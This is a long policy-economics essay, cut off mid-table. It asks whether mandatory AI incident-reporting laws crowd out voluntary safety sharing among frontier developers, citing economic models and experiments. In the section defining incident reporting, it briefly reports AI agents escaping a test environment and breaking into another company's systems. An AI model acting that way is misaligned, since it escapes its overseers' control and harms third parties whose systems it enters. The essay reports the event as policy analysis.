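# Does binding AI regulation displace voluntary safety cooperation between AI companies?

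## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

A small number of companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier models. They compete for customers, staff and investors, but they also share some risks. For example, a prompt that gets past the safeguards of one company's model may also get past a rival's. Six of these companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have agreed to exchange some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-funded non-profit. No law obliges them to do so. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain serious incidents to public authorities. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether such requirements displace the voluntary exchange or strengthen it.

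The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) makes the sharpest case for displacement. The FMF warns that if taking part in a sharing forum exposes contributors to reporting requirements, "organizations will rationally limit what they share". This could happen even if every company acts in good faith. Companies exchange safety knowledge because each expects something back, and disclosure carries little risk while the information stays among people who will use it to fix problems. If disclosure triggers a legal duty, the risk rises but the company learns no more in return. A careful lawyer would then advise holding back ambiguous findings first, such as odd behaviour in a test or an attack that almost worked, though rivals could have used these early warnings to prevent harm. Once some members share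 less, the others receive less and have less reason to contribute.

This is a prediction from an organisation whose members would bear the duties, and the FMF offers no measured case of it. It is also narrower than the general complaint about regulation. The Institute of Economic Affairs (2016), a free-market think tank, holds that state regulation "may crowd out voluntary solutions" because people come to assume that government always has a remedy, whereas the FMF objects to rules under which joining a forum triggers a duty to report. Some FMF members want reporting laws. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared five companies' policy statements and found OpenAI asking for incident reporting in every state law and Anthropic proposing a 15-day window for reporting the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

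The opposing claim is that voluntary cooperation is weak unless law backs it. Delmas and Keller (2005) observed that most voluntary environmental programmes lack explicit sanctions for free riders, members that benefit from others' efforts without doing their share. A sharing forum could have the same problem, because a company can read what its rivals send and send nothing of value back. Competition adds to the temptation to free-ride. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes a prisoner's dilemma in which every company would be better off if all kept to strong safety practices, but one that cuts corners while the others keep to them can gain a large lead.

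Companies' record on promises that carry no penalties gives this view some support. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on pledges that most of them had made in 2023. The average score was 53%, counting only what the companies had publicly documented. In September 2026, six companies signed further commitments, which President Trump called "morally binding". Nobody announced a way to enforce them, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) criticizes a comparison between outside evaluators inside AI companies and the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, arguing that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them.

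Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, apply the FMF's point about exposure to voluntary reporting. They argue that while reporting stays voluntary, companies that come forward face more scrutiny than companies that cooperate less. If so, a duty that covered every company might reduce this penalty for candour. But a statute does not guarantee candour. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines.

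Both claims could be true, because voluntary sharing could already be weak and a badly drafted law could weaken it further. The dispute is about whether a mandate increases or reduces cooperation, whatever its starting level.

### Terms

Voluntary safety cooperation is safety work that companies do with or for one another without a legal duty, such as passing on vulnerabilities or testing each other's models. A mandate is a binding legal duty with a penalty behind it. V₁ is the amount of voluntary cooperation under a mandate, and V₀ is the amount there would have been without it. A mandate crowds out voluntary cooperation if V₁ is smaller than V₀, and crowds it in if V₁ is larger. Psychologists and many economists use "crowding out" more narrowly, to mean that an outside incentive weakens a person's own wish to act. The wider sense fits companies better because legal advice alone can lead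 a company to cut its cooperation, whatever its staff want.

The Frontier Model Forum rightly separates three activities that often go under one name in this debate. One is information sharing, a continuing, reciprocal exchange of safety knowledge, usually among peers. A developer shares information when it discovers a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards) and describes it to rivals so that they can test their own models against it. It does so before any particular harm has occurred and expects similar help in return.

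Incident reporting means notifying an authority that a defined event has happened, usually because the law requires it. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. If OpenAI notified a state authority of the breach, that would be an incident report, though Arnold and Llerena doubt that the state statutes required one. OpenAI's public account of the breach was a voluntary disclosure.

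Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it. In the same case, that meant stopping the agents, finding out which systems they had reached and warning the people affected. Reporting can take time away from response. Where rapid reporting would interfere with mitigation, Arnold and Llerena therefore suggest giving a minimal notice first and a full report after the incident.

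The line between voluntary sharing and mandatory reporting blurs when a developer voluntarily briefs a government agency about a worrying capability, which the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) counts as information sharing. A mandate is most likely to absorb these briefings because they most resemble what a reporting law covers. Exchange among companies resembles it less. In slides for a workshop held two days after it published its brief, the FMF stated that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

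### How a mandate could lower or raise cooperation

Binding regulation could reduce cooperation in five main ways. People who shared information because they thought it right may lose that motivation once an outsider imposes a rule, as Cardenas (2000) found in experiments with Colombian villagers, who acted more selfishly under external regulation. Companies that cooperated to head off a law lose that reason once it passes; *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000) models this kind of pre-emptive effort. Legal exposure may grow, because a regulator or plaintiff can use what a company has disclosed, and *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* treats developers' reluctance to add to that exposure as an obstacle in its own right. Engineers and lawyers who would have prepared material for other companies may spend their time on compliance instead.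 Finally, managers may decide that meeting the legal minimum is enough.

Binding regulation could also encourage voluntary cooperation in four ways. First, a law can hold competitors to the same minimum standard, so that a company loses less ground by being careful. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes the EU's AI Act as raising the minimum in this way. Second, inspection can make commitments credible. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives this as the purpose of placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company. Third, lawmakers can legally protect what companies share. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes how the EU's aviation rules combine mandatory and voluntary reporting with non-punitive treatment and the removal of identifying details. Fourth, fear of a stricter law can lead companies to join a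 voluntary scheme. *Voluntary vs. Mandatory Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control* derives this effect for farms under a credible threat of compulsory rules.

Several of these routes can operate in the same company at once, so evidence that one exists does not establish the net effect. Some evidence is also relevant to a route but not to whether companies share information. In the model of competing laboratories in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a common rule reduces risk much more than one laboratory's restraint does. This result supports the argument for a shared floor, but the model is about the pace of development, and a company can slow down under a common rule without telling its rivals anything.

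Felstead argues that the possibility of antitrust action may deter rivals from working together on safety, even when the fear has little basis. This deterrent exists with or without an AI mandate, so it should be treated separately, as part of V₀. A new statute affects cooperation through this deterrent only if it reduces or increases the fear.

### What a test has to measure

Researchers cannot observe V₀ once a law is in force, so they have to estimate it. Comparing counts from before and after the law is not enough, because other things change too. Suppose that developers exchanged 40 useful warnings in the year before a law and 50 in the year after. If better models and more attacks would have raised the number to 70 without the law, then the law crowded out 20 warnings even though the count rose.

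Comparisons between companies are subject to a selection effect, because companies that join a voluntary programme already differ from those that stay out. In the scores that Wang and colleagues compiled, the six members of the FMF took the top six places, with a mean of 74.4% against 40.7% for the other ten. Membership may have helped, since the FMF publishes guidance on carrying out such commitments. But its members are also among the largest developers, with more staff for safety work and more public attention. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose whether a pledge changed anything they did, which the scores do not show. They also note that there is still little evidence on the merits of voluntary and mandatory approaches to AI.

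The starting date also matters because companies often see a law coming, and some volunteer in order to shape it. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes an executive at the aluminium company Alcoa who supported compulsory climate legislation and wanted the allocation of emission permits to reflect past progress, such as Alcoa's own 22.5% cut in greenhouse gases. In AI, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents several of Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards legislation that the company proposes. Cooperation in the months before a law may therefore already include the effect of regulatory threat, which is the prospect of a future law or stricter enforcement. If cooperation falls after enactment, this could mean that the threat has ended and that cooperation is no lower than if legislators had never taken up the subject. Researchers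 have to state whether their baseline is a world where the threat persists or one where it never arose.

The volume of information companies share is the easiest evidence to count, but it is a poor guide to the information's value. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, warn that a low reporting threshold can overwhelm a system with reports of doubtful use. Membership in a scheme is also weak evidence of cooperation. Brau and Carraro (2011), in *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets*, describe environmental programmes in which some firms achieved substantial results while others practised only "symbolic cooperation". In Wang and colleagues' scoring, all 16 companies earned the point for belonging to a forum or mechanism for sharing, but only 43.8% earned the point for belonging to one that shares information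 on risks.

A better measure would capture whether a company disclosed embarrassing facts early and in enough detail for others to act, and whether a recipient then fixed something. Outsiders can hardly judge either for AI companies at present. The Frontier Model Forum reports that its first year of sharing led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), an outside assessment from the autumn of the sharing agreement's first year, describes the details of the agreement's implementation and use as unclear.

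Crowding out is worrying when a mandate reduces voluntary acts that it does not cover. In an example from Arnold and Llerena, a duty to report arises only when a company carries out a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for assessments, so the company has a reason to assess less rigorously or not at all. Replacing a voluntary act with a required one should not by itself count as harmful crowding out, since every mandate that covers an existing voluntary practice does this. For example, if a developer has always chosen to tell a state office about serious incidents and the law starts to require those notices, the voluntary notices disappear by definition, but the office knows at least as much as before.

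Much of what can be learned about safety comes from those uncovered acts. Wei and Heim found that mandatory reporting across industries generally applies to severe harm, but most safety incidents harm nobody. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. If AI is at all similar, a law could bring in reports of every serious incident and still do damage by leading companies to say less about near misses. Such a law might still be worth having, because the reports it brings in could outweigh the warnings it suppresses.

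Convincing evidence of crowding out would therefore show that cooperation the law did not require became less frequent, less candid or less useful than a credible estimate of V₀. It would also show that the mandate caused the change, rather than fiercer competition or a recent scandal. Evidence of crowding in has to meet the same standard.

### Kinds of evidence

Economists' models show which assumptions produce crowding out and which produce crowding in, such as whether companies expect another law after the first, but not how large either effect is among AI developers. Experimenters can randomly assign a rule to some participants and not others, which supplies the counterfactual that field data lack. However, their participants are usually individuals playing for small sums, whereas AI developers are companies with legal departments.

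Statistical studies follow real companies under real laws, mostly outside AI, and must account for selection. Many also measure something other than information sharing between companies. Wei and Heim cite research which found that American laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. That is a good measure of whether a mandate helped the public, but it doesn't show whether companies then shared more or less with one another.

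Histories of information-sharing bodies in cybersecurity, aviation and nuclear power come closer to the behaviour in question and cover decades, but there are few cases, and a design that works in one industry can fail in another. When American rail regulators copied aviation's confidential reporting scheme, only 23 of 800 railway companies joined. The AI companies' own record bears most directly on the claim, but it is short and largely confidential. The first reporting laws also came at a time of rapid technical progress, public breaches and new voluntary pledges, any of which could have changed what companies tell one another.

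## Economic models of why companies cooperate and how a mandate changes their choice

Economists usually treat cooperation between companies as something that has to pay. Suppose that an AI developer has discovered a new jailbreak and is deciding whether to tell its rivals. It shares the finding if

r − c + t − qP > 0

where r is the value of what peers send in return, c is the competitive cost of helping them, t is the value of averting a law by cooperating, q is the chance that sharing leads to a penalty, and P is the size of that penalty. A mandate can change all of these terms. Economists have mostly studied them separately, in work on pollution and computer security, so anyone who applies their models to AI has to combine them.

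### Cooperating to avert a law

The theory comes from environmental economics. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models agreements between a regulator and a polluter under the threat of legislation, and *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) develops that work. The polluter compares the cost of an agreement with the expected cost of waiting. If a law would cost it $10 million and has a 40% chance of passing, the polluter gains from any agreement that costs less than $4 million. The regulator weighs the agreement's benefits against a 40% chance of the law's benefits. Both sides can gain, because a voluntary measure leaves the company free to choose the cheapest method. But the agreement may protect the environment less than the law would have, especially if the threat is weak or the company bargains well.

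*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models a threat of legislation that comes from consumers rather than a regulator. Consumers who want a law must first bear the cost of organising politically. Companies can discourage them by restraining themselves early, because people who already have part of what they want gain less from a campaign. The companies deter opponents by making them better off, whereas an established company usually deters a new competitor by making entry unprofitable. Consumers will forgo a campaign only if the restraint is worth at least as much to them as what they would gain from campaigning, after its costs.

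That argument assumes that consumers can see what the companies have done, but the sharing of safety information is hard to observe. Legislators can see that a forum exists and who belongs to it, but not whether a member sent its rivals a useful warning. The threat of a law should therefore produce memberships and published commitments more reliably than it produces candid exchange.

Companies may also free-ride, because one that helps avert a law benefits the whole industry, including competitors that did nothing. Segerson and Miceli's model avoids this problem by having only one company. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled several companies that face an emissions tax unless the industry as a whole meets a target, and found that some would still take part. A company can be better off staying in the scheme, even while others free-ride, if its leaving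 would trigger the tax. This is more plausible for six large AI developers than for an industry of hundreds, because the loss of one member would be easy to notice.

In these models, t drops to zero once the law passes, and any cooperation that depended on it ends. This is the clearest theoretical argument for crowding out, and it doesn't require any change in companies' motives or legal exposure. But it applies only where the threat was real. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* considers a government that turns to a voluntary programme because political opposition has made a tax impossible. In that case t was already close to zero, so a later law would displace very little cooperation in this way.

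The value of t can also persist after a law passes if companies expect a stricter one to follow, or if regulators reward companies that do more than the law requires. Innes and Sam (2008) contrast two programmes of the US Environmental Protection Agency. The earlier one was "enforcement neutral", so members got no relief from normal enforcement. The later one, Performance Track, offered members less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits. Rewards like these require a mandate because they work by easing its requirements.

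### What companies gain and lose by informing their rivals

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two companies that each spend money to protect their data. Company 1 spends x₁, company 2 spends x₂, and company 2 passes on a fraction θ₂ of what its spending produces. In the simplest version, company 1 is then as secure as if it had spent x₁ + θ₂x₂ by itself. It chooses x₁ to minimise

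φ(x₁ + θ₂x₂)L₁ + x₁

where φ is the chance of a breach and L₁ is the loss that a breach would cause. Company 1 stops spending when another dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar. It reaches that point at the same total, x₁ + θ₂x₂, whether or not its partner shares. Sharing therefore lowers its bill and leaves its security unchanged.

For example, suppose each company spends 100 when neither shares. If an outside body requires both to share half of what they learn, each spends about 67 and receives the equivalent of another 33 from the other. If company 1 then stops sharing but company 2 continues, company 2 has to spend 100 again. Half of that benefits company 1, which now needs to spend only 50 and so saves about 17. Company 2 has the same incentive to stop, and Gordon and colleagues prove that when companies choose how much to share, neither shares anything.

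This result does not depend on rivalry, because Gordon and colleagues assume that a company wins no customers when the other suffers a breach. Sharing fails because a well-informed partner does less research of its own and so has less to share in return. In the terms used here, a company that gives more reduces its own r.

In more general versions of the model, sharing can make security better or worse. In one numerical example, the recipient cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from about 0.185% to 0.194%. The recipient is still better off because it saves more than it loses. But the model leaves out harm to anyone outside the group, so the public might not be better off. This omission matters more for AI because many of the people at risk are neither developers nor customers.

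If someone can enforce sharing at no cost, both companies' total costs fall. This supports a mandate to share with peers, but it doesn't apply to laws that require reports to an authority. Gordon and colleagues also suggest a remedy that needs no law. The sharing body could charge each member for the losses other members suffer, less a fixed rebate, so that each would care about the others' breaches as much as its own. To set the charges, the body would have to verify every loss and know how spending affects risk, which seems infeasible for jailbreaks.

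Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result by adding customers and prices. In their model, two companies with competing products decide how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, and then set prices. If a company shares, its weaknesses may leak and drive customers away. They cite a case from January 2003, when the security company NGSS accused CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, of passing NGSS's vulnerability reports to third parties, and cut ties with it. Sharing also makes the rival's product more trustworthy, which increases demand for it.

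A company can gain by sharing security information with a rival. Sharing increases demand for the rival's product, so the rival can raise its price, which lets the company that shared raise its own. Sharing therefore softens price competition, and it is worth most where that competition is fiercest. Gal-Or and Ghose find that companies share more as their products become closer substitutes, provided that one company's investment in security does not take too many customers from the other. They also find that when one company shares more, the other responds by sharing and investing more. In the simplest version of Gordon and colleagues' model, the recipient instead invests less.

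The difference comes from the assumption that shared information increases demand for a rival's product. If it reduces that demand, the companies in Gal-Or and Ghose's model share nothing. The incentive to share also weakens if the information lowers the rival's cost per unit, because the rival can then afford to cut its prices. In AI, a warning that spares a competitor a public scandal may protect confidence in every developer's products. But a technique that makes safety filters cheaper to run on each query would help the competitor undercut the company that shared it. If companies reason this way, they will share warnings more readily than cost-saving techniques.

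*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one AI developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry. This shared reputation gives each developer a reason to warn the others and help them avoid mistakes, but it also encourages free riding. The paper predicts that developers will take too little care, because much of the cost of an accident would fall on their competitors.

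*The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) reviews several other models of voluntary sharing, whose results depend heavily on how closely the companies' risks are linked. In Hausken's model, companies share more when a breach at one endangers the other, and share nothing when there is no such link. This suggests that AI developers will exchange jailbreaks that work on several companies' models more readily than flaws that affect only one.

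Even under Gal-Or and Ghose's assumptions, companies acting independently share less than would maximise their joint profits, and the best level of sharing is higher still when customers' interests are included. Gal-Or and Ghose conclude that governments should encourage companies to coordinate on security while preventing them from coordinating on prices. They also find that a company that commits first shares more than it would if both chose at once, because it expects the other to follow.

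### Disclosure and penalties

Neither of these sharing models has a regulator who can punish a company. Laube and Böhme's own model does. In it, a law requires companies to report security breaches to an authority, which passes on the lessons. A company benefits from other companies' reports but not from its own, and reporting has a cost D, which covers paperwork and damage to its reputation. If it conceals the breach, it pays nothing extra unless an auditor finds out, in which case it pays D plus a sanction S. With a as the chance of an audit, a company that knows of a breach reports it only if

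D ≤ a(D + S)

or, put another way, if a is at least D/(D + S). Suppose that the breach itself costs the company 1, reporting costs 0.2 and the sanction is 1. The regulator then has to audit about one in six of the companies that report nothing. With no audits, companies have no reason to report, whatever the statute requires.

Auditors in this model cannot tell a company that hid a breach from one that never noticed it. In their illustrations, Laube and Böhme assume that detection systems miss a fifth of breaches, so some honest companies also pay the sanction. They find that enforcement lowers total costs when breaches spread easily between companies, reporting costs little, the authority passes on lessons effectively and companies detect most breaches. If these conditions hold too weakly, audits cost more than they save.

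One benefit of the penalty for ignorance is that it gives companies a reason to look for breaches. In a companion model, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015), Laube and Böhme found that companies under a reporting duty invest too much in detecting breaches and too little in preventing them, though some enforcement practices can shift the balance towards prevention. Arnold and Llerena worry that AI laws could have the opposite effect, because a company may assess its models less if only an assessment can trigger the duty to report. The two predictions are compatible, because a company will search harder if the law punishes it for missing an incident, and less hard if the law punishes it only for failing to report what it knew.

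*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) considers how to set penalties for people who report their own violations. Suppose a violation carries a fine of 10 and the state catches 30% of violators, so a violator expects to pay 3. If the state offers a fine of slightly less than 3 to anyone who confesses, violators will confess, because staying silent costs more on average. Breaking the law still costs them almost 3, so the rule deters violations about as well as before. The state also saves money because it no longer has to investigate the people who confess.

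This result holds as long as disclosure leaves a company no worse off than silence would, so the state need not forgive the violation. For the same reason, qP should count only the expected penalty that sharing adds. A company adds little to its legal risk by telling its peers about a serious incident that regulators would have discovered anyway. Regulators would rarely discover a near miss without help, so almost all of the legal risk comes from sharing it. Legal protection for sharing therefore matters most for minor and ambiguous findings.

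Both models concern reports to an authority, so they do not directly predict what companies tell one another. But a message to rivals can be evidence that a company knew about an incident it should have reported, and a company that foresees this will count the message as a legal risk. If messages did not provide such evidence, a reporting duty would leave qP unchanged for exchanges between peers.

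### An illustration with numbers

The figures in this illustration are invented. They show how the terms interact and say nothing about their actual size.

| Situation | r | c | t | qP | Total | Does the company share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law yet | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | +1 | Yes |
| Mandate without protection | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | −3 | No |
| Mandate with protection, peers contribute as before | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | No |
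| Mandate with protection, peers contribute more | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | +1 | Yes |

Before the law, the company loses slightly on the exchange itself, since it receives 3 and gives up 4. It takes part because cooperation helps prevent legislation, a motive described by Segerson and Miceli and by Maxwell and colleagues. A mandate without protection removes that motive and adds an expected penalty of 2. Laube and Böhme's model and Kaplow and Shavell's model explain this second change, because in both a company weighs what it would lose by disclosing against what it would lose by staying silent.

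Protection alone does not get the company to share again. It cancels the expected penalty, but t is still zero and the company still loses more from the exchange than it gains. For the company to share, a credible threat of a further law, a reward from the regulator or better information from peers has to add more than 1 to the total. In the last row, peers' contributions rise from 3 to 5, and the company shares again.

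The models differ on whether a mandate would raise r in this way. Gal-Or and Ghose's result suggests that it could, because any rule that gets one company to share more will lead others to share more too. Gordon and colleagues' result suggests that recipients would use the extra information to cut their own research. A duty to test AI models might avoid this problem by making every company produce findings, but a company can still keep its findings to itself.

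If r had been 5 before the law, the company would have gained from the exchange without any threat of legislation, and would have continued it under a mandate with protection. The claim that regulation displaces cooperation is therefore strongest for companies that cooperate mainly to please legislators. It is weaker for companies that value what they receive in the exchange, unless the law also exposes them to penalties.

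### Models built for AI

Researchers have begun to model AI regulation, but they mostly study how carefully companies develop their systems. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, mentions joint safety testing and shared benchmarks as ways to encourage cooperation, but leaves open how these would change companies' incentives to invest in risky capabilities. The existing models are useful here mainly for how they treat enforcement.

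*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between developers for a large prize. Safe work costs more. Unsafe work is s times as fast but carries a risk p of a disaster in which the unsafe developer loses all its gains. Developers as a group gain from unsafe work if (1 − p)s is greater than 1. When s is 1.5, this is true for any risk below one third, and developers tend to choose safety unprompted above a risk of about 78%. Between these two values, they would all do better if everyone worked safely, but competition pushes them towards unsafe work.

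A regulator who punishes all unsafe work can correct the middle range if the punishment is effective enough. But it also discourages fast development where the risk is low, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. The regulator cannot easily avoid this because nobody knows in advance how risky a new technology is.

Their alternative lets two developers promise each other to work safely, and the promise binds them only if both agree. If a developer promises and then works unsafely, either its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A developer that declines to promise faces no punishment, but the other developer then has no obligation to it and usually works unsafely too. In simulations, this arrangement preserved fast development when risk was low. When risk was in the middle range, it produced less unsafe work than punishment without promises did, and the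 difference was largest when punishment was costly to impose.

The result depends on two features of enforcement. First, developers can opt out without penalty, so those that intend to take risks have little reason to pretend otherwise. Second, the model assumes that a partner or institution always knows when a developer has broken its promise. Even with this perfect detection, some developers promise and cheat when punishment is inefficient, and they would gain more from cheating if they could hide it. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) finds a similar weakness in a model where bad publicity replaces fines. Media coverage encourages safe development in that model, but not if the information is too unreliable or too expensive to obtain.

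Han and colleagues also judge what is collectively best only by the developers' payoffs, so their model can treat a disaster risk of just under one third as acceptable. If harm to outsiders counted, unsafe work would be worth its risk in fewer cases, and a general rule against it would look less like over-regulation. The case for making promises enforceable would remain. Enforceable promises would combine law with voluntary action, since companies would choose whether to make a commitment and an institution would punish them for breaking it.

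*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a model in which a safety rule can reduce safety even when everyone obeys it. One company builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use, such as in hospitals. The builder invests in safety first, the specialist adds to that investment, and they divide the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company. "Weak" regulation means a low minimum. Enforcement is strict, so each company either complies or leaves the market.

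In their simplest example, the two companies divide the revenue equally, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and a company's cost is the square of what it invests. Without regulation, the builder invests 0.25 in safety and the specialist adds another 0.25, so the finished product has a safety level of 0.5. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.45, which is below the level it already reaches. The builder now knows that the specialist must reach 0.45 however much the builder invests. If the builder invests 0.25 as before, it earns 0.1875 from safety after costs. If it invests nothing, it earns 0.225. So it invests nothing, the specialist does just enough to comply, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.45.

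This is crowding out in the sense used here, because a mandate on one company reduces the voluntary effort of another. The result occurs because the builder moves first and can rely on the specialist to make up the shortfall. A minimum above 0.5 would have raised safety, as long as the specialist stayed in the market.

Laufer and colleagues also show that minimum standards for both companies can leave both better off. In the same example, suppose a rule requires a safety level of 0.5 from the builder and 1 for the finished product. Each company then earns 0.25 from safety, up from 0.1875, and the product is twice as safe. The companies could not have relied on a private understanding to achieve this, because the specialist would have gained by investing less once the builder had done its part. The rule lets each company count on the other's effort, which is the reasoning behind the argument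 that a common floor supports cooperation.

In this model, safety never falls when the regulator sets a minimum for the builder alone. This is somewhat reassuring about reporting laws for frontier AI, which apply to the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. But the model does not cover what developers tell one another.

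## Experiments on whether rules and penalties weaken the will to cooperate

The economic models treat a company's willingness to help as the sum of what it expects to gain and lose. People also help because they think it right, or because they would be ashamed to refuse. Motivation crowding theory holds that an outside reward or penalty can change these motives. If a new penalty makes refusal worse by F but also lowers the value someone places on cooperating for its own sake by d, cooperation becomes less attractive only when d is larger than F. A small penalty can therefore reduce cooperation, while a large one can increase it even if it destroys goodwill. Economists have tested this idea mostly on parents, villagers and students.

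### Small fines and weak enforcement

The best-known test took place in ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, recorded how often parents collected their children late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving ten or more minutes late, and the other four did not. In the six centres, late collections rose from an average of 8 a week per centre to about 16 while the fine applied. The centres then withdrew the fine without explanation, but late collections stayed high, at about 19 a week per centre over the last four weeks. In the comparison centres, they began at 10 a week and ended at about 8.

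Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and could not rule out either. One is that the fine may have changed what lateness meant to parents. Before the fine, they saw the teacher who stayed behind as generous and tried not to take advantage of her. Once lateness had a price, they felt free to buy as much as they liked. This does not explain why they kept coming late after the fine ended, so Gneezy and Rustichini have to add that people go on treating something as a commodity once they have seen it sold.

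The alternative explanation is that the fine changed the penalty parents expected, which requires no change in their conscience. Their contract gave a closing time but no consequence for missing it, so they may have feared something serious, such as the expulsion of their child. On this account, they learned from the fine that the owner would do nothing worse than charge them 10 shekels, and they still knew this after she stopped charging.

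By contrast, when a French city fined late parents, lateness fell over the first year. The city had consulted parents, explained the burden on staff, and tied the fine to the length of the delay and the family's income. It could also exclude the child as a last resort. Either explanation fits this result, because the city told parents that their lateness burdened staff and also had a penalty worse than the fine.

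Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999), in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, tested a rule with weak enforcement. They put 112 people from rural Colombia into groups of eight, and each person decided in every round how many months to spend gathering firewood. More firewood meant more income for the gatherer but dirtier water for the whole group. The group earned the most if everyone chose one month, but purely selfish players would have chosen six. When there was no rule and they could not talk, the villagers averaged about 4.4 months.

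After at least eight such rounds, Cardenas and colleagues told five of the groups that nobody should gather for more than one month. Each player had a one in sixteen chance of being inspected and fined for every month over the limit. Average gathering fell below two months in the first round under the rule, then climbed back to 4.1 by the last three rounds, statistically no different from before. The fines should have led even a selfish player to gather less, so Cardenas and colleagues infer that concern for others had weakened. They measured this concern as the gap between the number of months a player chose and the number that would have earned that player the most. In the regulated groups, the gap shrank from 3.5 months to 1.7.

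The other nine groups had no rule but could talk for three minutes between rounds. They cut their gathering to about 3.5 months and kept it there, and their gap grew from 3.2 months to 4.4. By the end they were earning about 26% more than the regulated groups.

Only five groups faced the rule, however, and one of them became more public-spirited under it. No group continued without either change, so the experiment lacks a direct estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The regulated groups' earnings fell from 403 to 366 points a round, but fines probably account for about half of that loss. Members of the regulated groups also could not talk to one another, whereas AI companies could still talk under a law. Cardenas and colleagues suggest that a rule developed with local groups might avoid the damage.

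### Control as a sign of distrust

In Haifa and Colombia, the penalty applied to the same conduct that the researchers measured, whereas the worry about AI regulation concerns helpful acts that the law leaves voluntary. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) tested a closer case. An agent had 120 points and could give some to a principal, who received double the amount. The principal could impose a minimum or leave the agent free. Agents gave 17.5 points on average under a minimum of 10, compared with 23 when the principal left them free. Falk and Kosfeld attribute the drop to agents who felt mistrusted and cut what they would otherwise have given beyond the minimum.

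Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated Falk and Kosfeld's experiment four times with 476 students. Some agents again reacted badly to control, but usually not enough to cancel the principal's gain from imposing a minimum. The original result is therefore better evidence that such reactions exist than that they are large.

The reaction also depends on who sets the minimum and whom it binds. Kessler and Leider (2012) found that a minimum both players had agreed to often did not reduce effort. In later experiments, the hidden cost disappeared when the minimum applied to both parties. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* describes a game with an added investor, in which a general restriction set in advance for all agents did less harm than one the principal imposed directly on one person. A statute is usually more like the general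 restriction. If these results carry over, a rule for all large developers should provoke less resentment than an order aimed at one.

*Enforcement May Crowd Out Voluntary Support for COVID-19 Policies* (Schmelz, 2021) reports a survey of 4,799 people near the end of Germany's first lockdown. It asked how far they would support various measures if the government left them voluntary and if it enforced them. A substantial share supported measures more when they were voluntary. This reaction was common for vaccination and a contact-tracing app but rare for masks, and less common among people who trusted the government. These were stated attitudes, so they do not settle whether enforcement would have lowered compliance. Even if a mandate annoys willing people, it can raise total compliance by making unwilling people comply.

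### Rules that strengthened cooperation

In other experiments, weak rules did no harm or increased cooperation. In *Why People Obey the Law*, Tyran and Feld (2002) gave 102 students in Switzerland 20 points each and put them in groups of three. Each point a student put into a common pot returned half a point to every member, so the group gained but the contributor lost half a point. A student who kept everything was therefore 10 points better off than one who gave everything. Tyran and Feld then introduced a "law" that required full contributions. Anyone who gave less was fined 4 points under the mild version, which was too little to make giving profitable, and 14 under the severe version.

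| Condition | Average contribution, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| No law | 30% |
| Mild law, imposed by the experimenters | 38% |
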